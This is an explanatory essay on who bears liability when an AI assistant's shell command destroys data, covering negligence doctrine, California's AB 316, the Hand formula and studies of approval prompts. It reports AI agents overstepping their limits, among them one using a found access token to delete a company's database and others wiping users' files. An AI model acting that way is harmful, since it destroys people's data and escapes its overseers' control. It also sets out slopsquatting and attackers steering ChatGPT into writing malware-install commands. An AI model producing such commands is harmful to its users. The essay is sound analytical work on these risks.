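# Who is responsible when an AI recommends a command and a person runs it

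## From a suggested command to an executed one

When a person describes a task, such as freeing disk space, AI assistants like ChatGPT and Claude reply with a command or short script to do it. Professional programmers use them this way, as do people who could not have written the command themselves. A wrong command can destroy files, expose private records or damage someone else's business, leaving someone to bear the loss.

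The assistant is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it. The user asked for help and ran the command. The provider is the company that supplies the assistant and writes its terms of service. An employer may also be involved if the user was at work. The person harmed may be the user or a third party.

### What one line can do

A terminal is a window where a person types instructions to a computer instead of clicking on icons, and the shell is the program that interprets those instructions. Under the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems (The Open Group, 2024), the shell reads a line, breaks it into words, expands any abbreviations, and runs the program named by the first word, with the remaining words as its arguments. None of these steps checks whether the line matches what the person wanted.

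On Linux and macOS, the program for deleting files is `rm`. According to the manual page for GNU `rm`, the common Linux version, it does not remove folders by default, and in some situations it prompts before deleting. The `-r` option makes it delete a folder and everything inside, and the `-f` option makes it skip all prompts and ignore targets that do not exist. The GNU version refuses to delete the root folder `/`, which contains the whole system, but this protection does not cover the folders below it.

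The manual warns people who want to destroy secrets that someone can usually recover the contents of a removed file. It is therefore a little too strong to call such a deletion irreversible, as people often do. But recovery takes time and often money, and it may fail. On the support forum of Cursor, an AI code editor, an apparent staff reply told a user who had lost a drive to write nothing more to it, because every new write lowers the chances of recovery.

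### The designer's command

The following example is invented. A freelance designer wants to clear the temporary files of old projects, gives an assistant the name of the folder, and receives this line:

`rm -rf /data/client archive/tmp`

The designer pastes the command into a terminal and presses Enter. The folder's name contains a space, and the path is not in quotation marks. Under the POSIX rules, an unquoted space separates words, so `rm` receives two targets, `/data/client` and `archive/tmp`. The first is a real folder, full of current work, and `rm` deletes it. The second does not exist in the terminal's current folder, and `-f` suppresses the error message. The temporary files are still there. With quotation marks, as in `rm -rf "/data/client archive/tmp"`, the command would have done what the designer wanted.

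The loss totals 12,000, in euros under European law and in dollars under American law. It consists of 2,000 to recover family photos from the deleted folder, 6,000 for the designer's lost client work, and 4,000 lost by a customer who depended on the files.

Several steps lead from the request to the loss, and the legal arguments concern different ones. The first is the request, which is usually short and leaves out context. An assistant in a chat window cannot inspect the disk, so it could not have known that a folder named `/data/client` sat beside the archive, or whether the designer kept backups. That lack of access is a weaker excuse than it seems, because the name the designer supplied contained a space, which was enough to show that the line needed quotation marks.

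At this point the generated command is only text. The assistant may also explain what each option does, suggest making a backup, or advise listing the folder's contents first. In the example, the assistant says, without any warning, that the command clears temporary files. The designer then copies the command, and could at this moment read it, change it or ask about it. How well people check commands is a separate, empirical question.

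When the designer presses Enter, the shell runs the line with the designer's permissions. *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, published by the software company Docker, describes an AI tool that executes commands itself as one that "runs as you, on your filesystem, with your credentials". A pasted line has the same access, and the operating system treats it exactly like a line the designer wrote. The command takes effect at once, but the designer may not notice for days, since `rm` normally prints nothing when it succeeds.

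The error in the example is an old one. In November 2001 Apple released an installer for its music program iTunes 2 that could delete whole disks. According to 512 Pixels' *The Terrible Tale of iTunes 2*, the installer's script built a path from the name of the user's disk without quotation marks, so a space in the name split the path in two. Apple withdrew the installer within a day and reportedly offered, quietly, to pay for data recovery. Spinellis (2001), in *Risks of the space character in Unix filenames*, traced the fault to the way Unix shells split words and counted dozens of suspicious constructions in the scripts of working operating systems. ShellCheck's *SC2114*, from the manual for a program that checks shell scripts, describes a similar case in which a stray space made a graphics driver's script delete `/usr`, a main system directory, instead of a single subfolder.

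Given these precedents, a provider can hardly claim that no one could have foreseen the missing quotation marks. But experienced programmers at large companies made the same mistake and missed it in review, which makes it harder to blame a designer for not seeing it. The iTunes case also differs from the designer's in a way that matters legally, because Apple's customers ran an installer and were never shown the command.

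No one knows how often ordinary users lose data by following an assistant's instructions. For *AI probably does lead to more computer security disasters*, Kayser-Bril (2026) asked computer repair shops in Germany whether they had seen such customers. Shops in Bonn and Schweinfurt had seen none. A data recovery specialist in Munich had seen several, whose chatbots had encouraged them to test and reboot damaged drives, which can make the damage worse. Three shops are a small sample, and Kayser-Bril found no study of how assistants affect the habits of non-programmers.

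### Who starts the command

The designer copied the command into the terminal manually. Other products shorten or remove that step, and the main difference is who starts the command.

| Arrangement | What the person does | What starts the command |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy-paste workflow | Carries the text to a terminal and presses Enter | The person |
| "Run" button | Clicks a button beside the suggested command | The person, through the assistant's interface |
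| Approval prompt | Answers a request for permission | The tool, once the person agrees |
| Automatic execution | Sets the task and the permissions beforehand | The tool |

A "run" button removes the interval between copying a command and running it, when the user controls the text. The provider's own software, rather than the user, then delivers the command to the shell.

Approval prompts and automatic execution are features of coding agents, programs in which an AI model runs commands itself to carry out a task. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, offers both. In its Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the program stops and waits for the user's approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. In its auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place. Auto mode has been the built-in default for interactive sessions in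 the terminal and the VS Code editor since a version released in 2026, though Anthropic warns that it "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations. Some permission prompts include a single option that both approves the current command and switches the whole session to auto mode.

OpenAI's agent, Codex, combines an approval policy with a sandbox, which limits the files a command can touch. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that in the usual preset, Codex runs commands inside the working folder automatically and needs approval to change anything outside it. Codex would therefore have asked for approval before running the designer's command only if `/data/client` was outside that folder. For folders without version control, which records successive changes to files, Codex recommends starting in read-only mode. Users can also switch off both the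 sandbox and the approval prompts, but OpenAI labels this combination "not recommended".

Most of the deletions that made news in 2026 involved agents. In July, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI described a handful of reports of GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleting files (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Most commonly, the user had enabled full access without the sandbox or automatic review. The model would try to create a temporary directory by redefining the setting that records the location of the user's home folder, and would then delete the home folder itself by mistake.

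Two months later, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that Claude Code had deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in just over 100 seconds. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The test area contained 614 folders that were pointers to the working files, and the agent followed them during a cleanup. It removed about 55,550 files, only about 7,300 of which were meant to be deleted. Commenters on Reddit mostly blamed the developer for neglecting basic precautions. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a similar loss outside programming, in which an agent given a clerical task deleted a year of an academic's lecture notes.

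### The PowerShell deletion

A February 2026 case resembles the designer's and shows how hard it can be to establish who did what. A developer asked ChatGPT Codex, running model version 5.3, for help removing "pycache" folders, which hold temporary files created by the programming language Python. As a result, the developer lost nearly everything on their F: drive. Gizmochina's *Single character in AI generated script wipes developers hard drive* (2026) lists project files and data from Docker, a tool for running software in isolation, among the losses. Backups restored some of the data.

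The technical account is reasonably clear. Windows has two shells, the older `cmd` and the newer PowerShell, which treat quotation marks differently. The script was in PowerShell but used `cmd` for the deletion. To pass a quotation mark as an ordinary character, a script has to put an escape character before it. Microsoft's documentation specifies a backtick for PowerShell, but the generated script used a backslash. The folder's path was reduced to that single backslash. The Windows deletion command `rmdir` treats a path that begins with a backslash as starting at the root of the drive, and Microsoft cautions that the options `/s` and `/q` together delete an entire directory tree without confirmation. As in the designer's command, the shell misread where a path began and ended, and an option had turned off the confirmation prompt that might have exposed the error.

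The accounts disagree about who ran the script. Gizmochina reports that the user asked for a script and that the script deleted the drive, but does not say who ran it. *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* (Herter, 2026) is no clearer. Itdaily's *ChatGPT Codex erases hard drive after minor typo* refers to the command "the developer executed" and holds the developer partly to blame. Yet it adds that the damage would have been smaller if Codex had not had access to the whole drive, which makes sense only if Codex was acting on the drive itself. TechRounder's blog post *When Your AI Deletes Your Drive* says instead that the developer ran the agent with full permissions and no human approved anything, but it names no source for this.

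Codex could have run the script itself or written it for the developer to run. *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the model as one for long tasks involving tools and "complex execution", but it can also write scripts for other people to run. Similar reports make execution by the tool somewhat more likely. In *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes a Codex agent running a cleanup through the same pair of shells and apparently deleting a whole workspace. The reply on Cursor's forum called this combination "a known class of bugs on Windows" and advised the user to turn off automatic running of terminal commands. None of this settles who ran the script in the February case. If the developer ran it, they chose to start it and could have inspected the text first. If the agent ran it with full permissions, the developer's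 only decision was to grant them, and responsibility depends on whether that was careless and whether the provider should have offered such a setting without stronger safeguards.

### Who might have to pay, and on what ground

In the designer's case, the obvious candidates for responsibility are the designer and the provider. The designer bore 8,000 of the loss and could be sued for the customer's 4,000. If an employee had run the same command on an office computer, the employer could also be liable to the customer. One company may also build a coding tool around a model that another company trained. Herter directs some of the criticism at the Windows command line, where a punctuation mistake can produce a command that erases a drive without further safeguards.

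Users sometimes ask providers for compensation. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, another post on OpenAI's forum, a user asked the company to consider compensation after buying new hardware and spending a long time trying to recover files. Such a request appeals to the company's goodwill, whereas a legal claim needs legal grounds.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness, and it is best known for its use against makers of defective products. Comparative fault reduces or bars an injured person's compensation according to their share of the blame. An intervening cause is a later act that may end an earlier party's liability. The provider's most natural defence is that the designer's pressing Enter was such an act.

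## What people check before running a command

The provider can argue in its defence that pressing Enter was an intervening cause. That argument is strongest if the designer had a real chance to catch the mistake first. Catching it could involve being able to read the command, predict its effect on this particular machine, and notice what the assistant did not know when it wrote the command.

A person can understand a command fully and still lose files by running it, because its effect also depends on what is on the disk, which the command doesn't show. Even if the designer had understood every part of the line, including the effect of the unquoted space, they might still have pressed Enter because they had forgotten that the folder `/data/client` existed and assumed `rm` would find nothing there.

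A person doesn't need to know shell syntax to notice what an assistant doesn't know. The designer only had to realise that the assistant had never seen the disk, and then look before deleting. Replacing `rm -rf` with `ls`, which lists a folder's contents, would have shown the current client work.

Professionals get this wrong too. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, describes an engineer whose new laptop had a small setup mistake. As a result, Claude Code treated the live version of a website as duplicates and erased it, along with years of course data. An executive at the code review company CodeRabbit told Nolan about AI-written code that looked valid and might have passed a quick review, but rested on wrong assumptions about the company's system and would have taken down the database. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists "honest mistakes"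 of this kind among the reasons an agent does damage, for example when it treats a shared resource as a test one. A chat assistant, unlike an agent, cannot inspect the machine, so a person who copies and pastes its commands has more to notice.

### Approval prompts

Most of the measurements come from coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic had earlier put the figure at 93%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve those too. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which is more informative because it shows that they do object to some things, though they may simply have more opinions about a plan than about a command.

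Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom a research vendor hired for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the prompt appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The AI model that reviews commands in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

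Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers had no files of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than they would be at home. But the effect is so large that some of it would probably occur outside the test too. Even early in a session, about five in six testers approved. That figure is the closest to the designer's situation, since someone who pastes a single command has not just clicked through fifty others.

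Asking people to set rules in advance does not seem to solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan had participants supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The study compared approving every action, approving only those a model referred to them, and writing standing rules beforehand. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that standing rules blocked the least overreach among the study's 113 participants. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to decide when an action came up, and they then explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

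Practitioners describe their own habits more favorably. Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. However, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 23.4% said they would never let an agent delete anything. A deletion command may therefore get more attention than the average request.

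*Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) found that developers stopped the agent early 61% of the time when its response included terminal commands, nearly three times as often as when it did not. The researchers took this as a sign that the commands were unwelcome, since the agent often ran them without being asked. The finding doesn't show that developers recognised dangerous commands.

Commands are hard to check partly because of what the approval prompt shows. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys existing products and concludes that most prompts show only the raw command on a single line, the least informative form. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed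 the command but not what it would do to the files. Even a short command like `python3 setup.py` can look routine, but approving it means agreeing to everything inside the script.

This last finding applies directly to copying and pasting commands, because the designer also saw a bare line with no preview of its effect. The approval rates apply less well. An agent interrupts people dozens of times in a session with commands they did not ask for, whereas the designer asked for one command and had to paste it into the terminal, which should make a person pay more attention. But the people in these studies were mostly developers and testers, who could in principle read the commands, and many people who paste commands from a chat window cannot read them.

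### Code review as a precedent

Programmers have long used code review, in which a colleague reads a proposed change before it becomes part of the project. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) summarises the older research. At Microsoft, Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments and found that 14% concerned defects. Czerwonka and colleagues later put the share at about 15% and found that at least half of the comments were about how easy the code would be to maintain. These are shares of comments, so they don't show what share of the bugs reviewers caught. Review appears to help. Across three open-source projects, McIntosh and colleagues found more defects after release in components where few people had taken part in the reviews.

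Farrag and Saber conclude more narrowly that an approval records the reviewer's action but not what the reviewer understood. A pasted command leaves even less evidence. The terminal's history may show that the command ran, but no record shows whether the designer read it, which will matter if a provider relies on a contractual duty to check.

The early evidence on AI-written code was mixed. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. Kayser-Bril cites a 2023 comparison that found no significant difference in critical mistakes between AI-written and human-written code. Models have improved a great deal since then, so neither result is a good guide to how often current assistants make mistakes. But the participants' misplaced confidence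 was a human failing, and better models won't necessarily correct it.

How carefully developers review an AI's code is a poor guide to how carefully they check its commands. In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the AI's code, 61% often let at least one kind of agent action pass without looking at it closely, compared with 67% of the rest, and the difference was not statistically significant. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line display of what a change adds and removes, less often let destructive or privileged commands through without a close look, though the habit may not be the cause.

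Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey relies on self-reports and its sample does not represent developers in general, but it gives little reason to think a general warning in the interface would have changed what the designer did.

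### Running it to find out

Like the designer, people who program for research usually run the assistant's code themselves. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 written accounts from a 2025 survey, mostly of researchers at American universities. Each respondent described one recent task and how they decided the AI's output was acceptable. Respondents mentioned running the code in 52.8% of the accounts, more often than inspecting the output or reading the code. Only 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% a check by another person. Some who wrote that the code worked may well have read it first, so the share who read it is probably higher than the share who mentioned doing so.

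Running code is a sensible way to check a chart or a calculation, since the researcher can discard a wrong result and try again. But running a command that deletes files does the damage, so the most common check in this study is useless in the designer's case unless the designer first tries the command on a copy of the files.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that less experienced programmers trusted the tool more than themselves, while experienced programmers trusted themselves more. People's confidence in their own evaluation was not reliably related to the methods they reported using, so a user who sincerely says "I checked it" may have done very little checking.

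Psychologists call the tendency to accept a computer's output with too little checking automation bias. It is much older than chatbots, and the classic examples come from aviation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have an obvious answer that is wrong. According to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*, participants with AI help accepted correct answers 93% of the time and wrong ones about 80%. If these figures carry over to commands at all, people may accept a bad command nearly as readily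 as a good one. But a wrong test answer does the participant little harm, so someone about to delete files has more reason to stop and think.

None of this concerns ordinary users pasting commands. Kayser-Bril, writing for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, noted in March 2026 that there were no studies of lay users pasting AI-written commands, and none appears to have come out since.

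The nearest experiment is *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025), in which 15 people who were not security professionals set up a Windows computer with a chatbot's help. The chatbot gave sound advice for the first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a model they had trained to give bad advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters. Eight participants followed all of the bad advice and four followed some of it.

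One participant had no experience with firewalls and so followed the firewall instructions despite reporting "little confidence in their correctness". The sample was tiny, and participants used a virtual computer with none of their own data on it and no internet access to look anything up. They also changed settings through menus rather than pasting commands.

Still, participants were most suspicious of the advice on screen locks and encryption, which clashed with what they already believed, and more trusting of the advice on antivirus software, where the false justification sounded plausible. A freelance designer is unlikely to believe anything that would make a missing pair of quotation marks look wrong.

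### Commands that survive a careful reading

Sometimes even a competent reader would find nothing wrong with a command. Programmers can use one short command to install a package, which is a bundle of code published by other people, from a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. AI models sometimes write such a command with a package name that does not exist. An attacker can register that name, publish malicious code under it, and wait for someone to run the command. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

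*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 on nearly 40,000 programming requests each. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models named did not exist. An earlier study of 2024 models found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones, so the worst performers have improved while the best have changed little. All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of those names could reach the customers of several providers.

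Attackers do not yet seem to exploit invented names on a large scale. About 1% of the names were registered within six months, and registering a name is not itself malicious. But at least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries removed.

*Names Can Hurt* (2026) looks at coding models that people run on their own computers. A checking program flagged 179 of 823 package mentions (21.7%) as invented, although half of the flagged names did exist. The program flagged those for suspicious descriptions, which do not prove that a package is harmful.

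The obvious precaution is to check that the package exists, but this no longer works once an attacker has registered the name. The user then has to judge who published the package, which isn't shown in the command. Reading the command more carefully would not help, so the user is harder to blame than if the flaw had been visible on the screen.

Attackers have also planted commands in conversations. In December 2025 the security company Huntress investigated an infected Mac whose owner, like the designer, had wanted to clear disk space and had searched the web for instructions. Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* reports that a top search result led to a shared ChatGPT conversation with polite instructions and a terminal command that installed password-stealing software. The conversation was real and sat on OpenAI's own site, but an attacker had steered the chatbot into producing it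 and then made it public. Huntress found similar conversations on Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. Engadget's *Hackers tricked ChatGPT, Grok and Google into helping them install malware* adds that the attackers paid to push the conversations up the search results. Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* reports that researchers were still finding new variants of the attack the following August.

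Huntress argues that the victims were not careless, because everything they did would have been normal if the help had been genuine. But the company also advises people never to run terminal commands from unfamiliar sources, and a stranger's shared conversation is an unfamiliar source. The attacker is the first person to blame. Because the victim in this case had not asked the assistant anything, the claim against the provider would be about hosting and displaying the conversation, not about answering a customer incorrectly.

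### The comparison with web forums

People copied commands from strangers long before chatbots existed. Huntress lists Stack Overflow, Apple's support forums and Reddit among the places where people routinely do this. A provider could argue that AI has changed nothing, because a stranger on a forum could not see the designer's disk either, and few people would expect that stranger to pay for the lost files.

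The reply is right about pasting, and right that users need to look before deleting. But it also weakens the provider's position, because if pasting commands without much thought is an old and well-known habit, a company that supplies commands to the public can hardly claim to be surprised by it.

People may not trust online advice and chatbots equally. Kayser-Bril argues that lay people had some doubts about solutions they found online and are probably far more confident in what a chatbot gives them, though he calls this argument largely theoretical. The Munich data recovery specialist he interviewed said that chatbots go along with a customer's wish to fix a drive alone even when that is impossible. A person on a forum may refuse, as the apparent staff member on Cursor's forum did in telling a user to write nothing more to the lost drive.

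A forum answer is also public, so other readers can try it, correct it or warn against it, and later visitors can see their comments. Nobody else had seen the command the assistant gave the designer. But an assistant can immediately answer "what exactly will this delete?", which a forum seldom does. The designer did not ask. The assistant might have repeated its mistake, but asking would have taken only a few seconds.

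The biggest difference may be who fills in the details. A forum answer would probably have given a general pattern such as `rm -rf /path/to/folder` and left the designer to insert the folder's name. If the designer had then typed the name without quotation marks, the error would have been the designer's own. In this case, the assistant received the folder's name, which contained a space, and wrote the faulty command itself.

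## Negligence: dividing fault between the adviser and the person who acts

The designer's command could lead to two lawsuits. The designer might sue the provider over the 8,000 in lost photos and client work, and the customer might sue the designer, the provider or both for the remaining 4,000. Anyone who sues in negligence has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it by acting carelessly, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm.

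The California Senate Judiciary Committee, in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), quotes the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause others through "want of ordinary care or skill", except to the extent that the injured person brought the injury on themselves, deliberately or carelessly. Under that exception, the designer could lose most of the claim.

### Duty, breach, causation and damage

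A provider that writes a command for a particular person to run would find it hard to deny owing that person a duty of care. The customer's claim is harder to establish because the provider never dealt with the customer, who lost only money. American and English courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss unless the parties had a special relationship. The designer's claim is stronger in this respect because the deleted files belonged to the designer, although courts have disagreed about whether deleting data counts as property damage. The calculations below assume that a court would compensate the whole 12,000, which favors both claimants.

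Courts measure carelessness against an imagined reasonable person, whatever the defendant's own abilities. In an English case of 1837, a farmer's haystack caught fire and burned his neighbour's cottages, and the farmer argued that he had honestly used his best judgment. The court answered that individual judgment is "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual", so the law requires the caution of a person of ordinary prudence (Open Casebook, *The Modern Negligence Standard*).

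So if the customer sues, the designer cannot use ignorance of computers as a defense. But a court would compare the designer with a reasonable person in similar circumstances, and an ordinary user of a chat assistant doesn't know how a shell treats spaces, though they know that deleted files are hard to recover and that paid work needs a second copy. The designer was more careless in not looking before running the command and in having no usable backup than in failing to notice that the quotation marks were missing.

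One wrong command does not prove that the provider was careless. A model that answers millions of requests will get some of them wrong however well the provider tests it, so the claimant has to identify something the provider should have done differently. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, argues that developers cannot predict which error a model will make, and that this makes the usual requirement that harm be foreseeable hard to apply. Some scholars reply that foreseeing the general class of error is enough. Yao accepts that this helps to establish a duty of care, but says that it doesn't settle how to share fault among several people.

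Programmers have documented this exact mistake for at least 25 years, and the model's provider can test for it by asking the model for commands that act on folders with spaces in their names. A court would want to know whether the provider ran such tests and what it did with the results.

To decide causation, a court first asks whether the harm would have happened anyway. The client folder would have survived if the assistant had included the quotation marks or if the designer had not pressed Enter, so the omission and the keystroke are both causes. *CACI No. 431. Causation*, a model jury instruction from the Judicial Council of California, cites a decision under which a defendant whose carelessness was a substantial factor in the harm cannot avoid responsibility just because another person's conduct was also a substantial factor.

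The provider has a stronger defense if the designer complains about the missing warning rather than the missing quotation marks, because it can argue that the designer would have ignored a warning. Anthropic's experiment lends some support to that argument, since most of the testers approved a plainly dangerous command.

### Whether pressing Enter ends the provider's liability

When an intervening cause ends the earlier party's liability, American courts call it a superseding cause. Many of them follow the Restatement of Torts, a summary of the case law by judges, professors and lawyers. The law firm Goldberg Segalla (2022) reports a Washington appeal in which the court applied the Restatement's test. Under that test, a court considers whether the later act caused a different type of harm from the one the original carelessness threatened, whether the act or its results were extraordinary,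 and whether the act operated independently of the situation the earlier party had created.

All of these count against the provider. The faulty command put the wrong files at risk, and those are the files the designer lost. Running a command one has just requested is ordinary, and here it depended entirely on what the assistant had written. In California the provider would carry the burden of proof. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025), it would have to show that a reasonable person would consider the later conduct "a highly unusual or an extraordinary response to the situation".

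The designer's carelessness does not help the provider much either. The Supreme Court of California has quoted two sections of the Restatement on this point. Under one, a later careless act does not end the first party's liability if that party should have realised that someone might act that way, and providers can hardly deny that they should have. Under the other, a later act does not end liability, whether it is innocent, careless or criminal, if the likelihood of that act is the hazard that makes the first party careless. A faulty command harms nobody until somebody runs it, so writing one is careless only because somebody probably will.

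A serious argument on the other side is that the designer was a competent adult whom nobody rushed or forced, and who could have read the line, changed it or thrown it away. In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) take this view of generative AI when a user prompts it and selects from its output. They argue that because the roles of person and machine stay distinct, liability traces to the human's decisions, much as a calculator isn't to blame for a faulty equation. They reserve their more radical proposal, strict or no-fault compensation schemes, for systems that choose their own steps.

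The calculator comparison works when the user enters the wrong sum. But the designer gave the AI a correct folder name and a sensible request, and it returned a wrong answer. People who buy calculators do not expect to check the arithmetic by hand, and somebody should tell them if they need to.

The argument from free choice also depends on what the person chose. The designer chose to clear some temporary files, not knowing that the command would delete a client's work. Open Casebook's *Proximate Cause (Scope of Liability)* reproduces an older version of this idea, in which the law treats other people's normal and prudent acts as conditions of the harm rather than its causes, and the original wrong as operating through an "innocuous medium". That description fits a user who runs a command that would look safe even to a careful reader, such as one that installs a malicious package with a plausible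 name. It fits the designer less well, since the designer was not especially prudent.

Free choice counts for more as the user's knowledge grows. If the assistant had written "this will delete /data/client, so check that folder first" and the designer had run the line without checking, a court could fairly put most or all of the loss on the designer. The same goes for someone who saves a command and runs it months later on a different machine. Deliberately using a command against a former employer's server is the strongest candidate for a superseding cause, but even then a court wouldn't automatically find one. Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* quotes a court's remark that the old rule on criminal acts has lost its "dogmatic rigidity".

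These rules all concern the act of a third person, and the designer is a third person only when the customer sues the provider. If the designer sues the provider, the designer is the claimant, and courts usually respond to a claimant's carelessness by reducing the compensation. The designer's free choice is therefore likely to affect how much the provider pays the designer more than whether it pays at all.

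### California's AB 316

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assembly Bill 316 added this rule as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since 1 January 2026.

Few defendants had tried this argument, and the Senate committee knew of none who had succeeded. It cited a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline described the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars.

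The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that California's AB 316 would exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The Legislature's analysis for the Senate's final debate, *AB 316* (2025), records amendments of 2 September 2025 to clarify the point. The enacted section lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

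Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the bill's author, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's statement, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, described it as a small step that did not lighten the claimant's burden of proof. The second description fits pasted commands better. A provider sued by the designer will argue that the designer ran the command. The section leaves that argument open, and the provider can make it without claiming that the AI acted alone.

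The ban may trouble the designer more, because it also covers people who used AI. If the customer sues, the designer cannot answer that the assistant did it, though they can still argue that the provider was careless. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted", and it most naturally applies to automatic execution, where the software itself started the command. It is less clear whether a provider may argue that nobody at the company wrote or approved the line because the model composed it unaided. That argument comes close to the forbidden defence, but the section does not specify whether the ban applies when a person then ran the command.

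### When a precaution is worth its cost

Arguments about carelessness often come down to a precaution that somebody left out. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, the American judge Learned Hand expressed the problem as algebra. Let B be the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. A precaution is due when

B < P × L

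If 1 in 100,000 of an assistant's commands causes a loss as large as the designer's 12,000, each command carries an expected loss of 0.12. Due care then requires a warning that costs 0.01 per command, including the time it takes to read, but not a manual check that costs 0.25, or 15 seconds of someone's time at 60 an hour. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real value of P, the probability of a loss.

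This version of the formula assumes that the precaution always works. If it sometimes fails, the formula should compare its cost with the expected loss it prevents. Suppose people heeded a warning as often as Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command. At a rate of 13.6%, the warning would save about 0.016 per command, and the provider would still have to give it. At 5%, the refusal rate after 50 or more prompts, it would save 0.006, less than it costs. A provider that attaches the same warning to every harmless command may therefore weaken the case for giving one.

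An average over all commands also hides large differences between them. Many only list, copy or search for files. A command that deletes a whole folder without asking is much riskier. Checking it manually becomes worthwhile once P exceeds 0.25 / 12,000, or 1 in 48,000. If such deletions went wrong once in 1,000 times, the expected loss would be 12, compared with 0.25 for spending 15 seconds on `ls`. A court can therefore find the designer careless without expecting people to study every command they paste. Likewise, the provider could save its warnings for deletions, which the software can easily recognise.

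Adding the missing quotation marks would have been even less of a burden than adding a warning. The only real burden is training and testing the model to include them reliably, and that is spread over every command it writes. This small burden is the designer's best argument that the provider was careless.

Juries seldom see the formula. Judges usually ask them what a reasonably careful person would have done, and jurors may dislike a company that weighs a small saving against the loss of someone's family photos. The formula is more useful for identifying which facts matter.

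### Backups, undo and the PocketOS loss

Backups and undo functions reduce L. If most users kept copies and the typical loss fell to 600, the expected loss per command would be 0.006, and even the warning at 0.01 would no longer be required. An undo function is itself a precaution, so a company may be careless for not offering one.

In April 2026, PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental businesses, lost the database it kept with Railway, a hosting company. In Railway's account of the loss, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that an AI agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found an access token on the user's machine. The token gave access to the entire account, and the agent used it to send a deletion request to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs send instructions to the service.

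Someone who deleted the same data through Railway's web dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Railway recovered the database and then gave API deletions the same 48 hours, as it announced on 1 May in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

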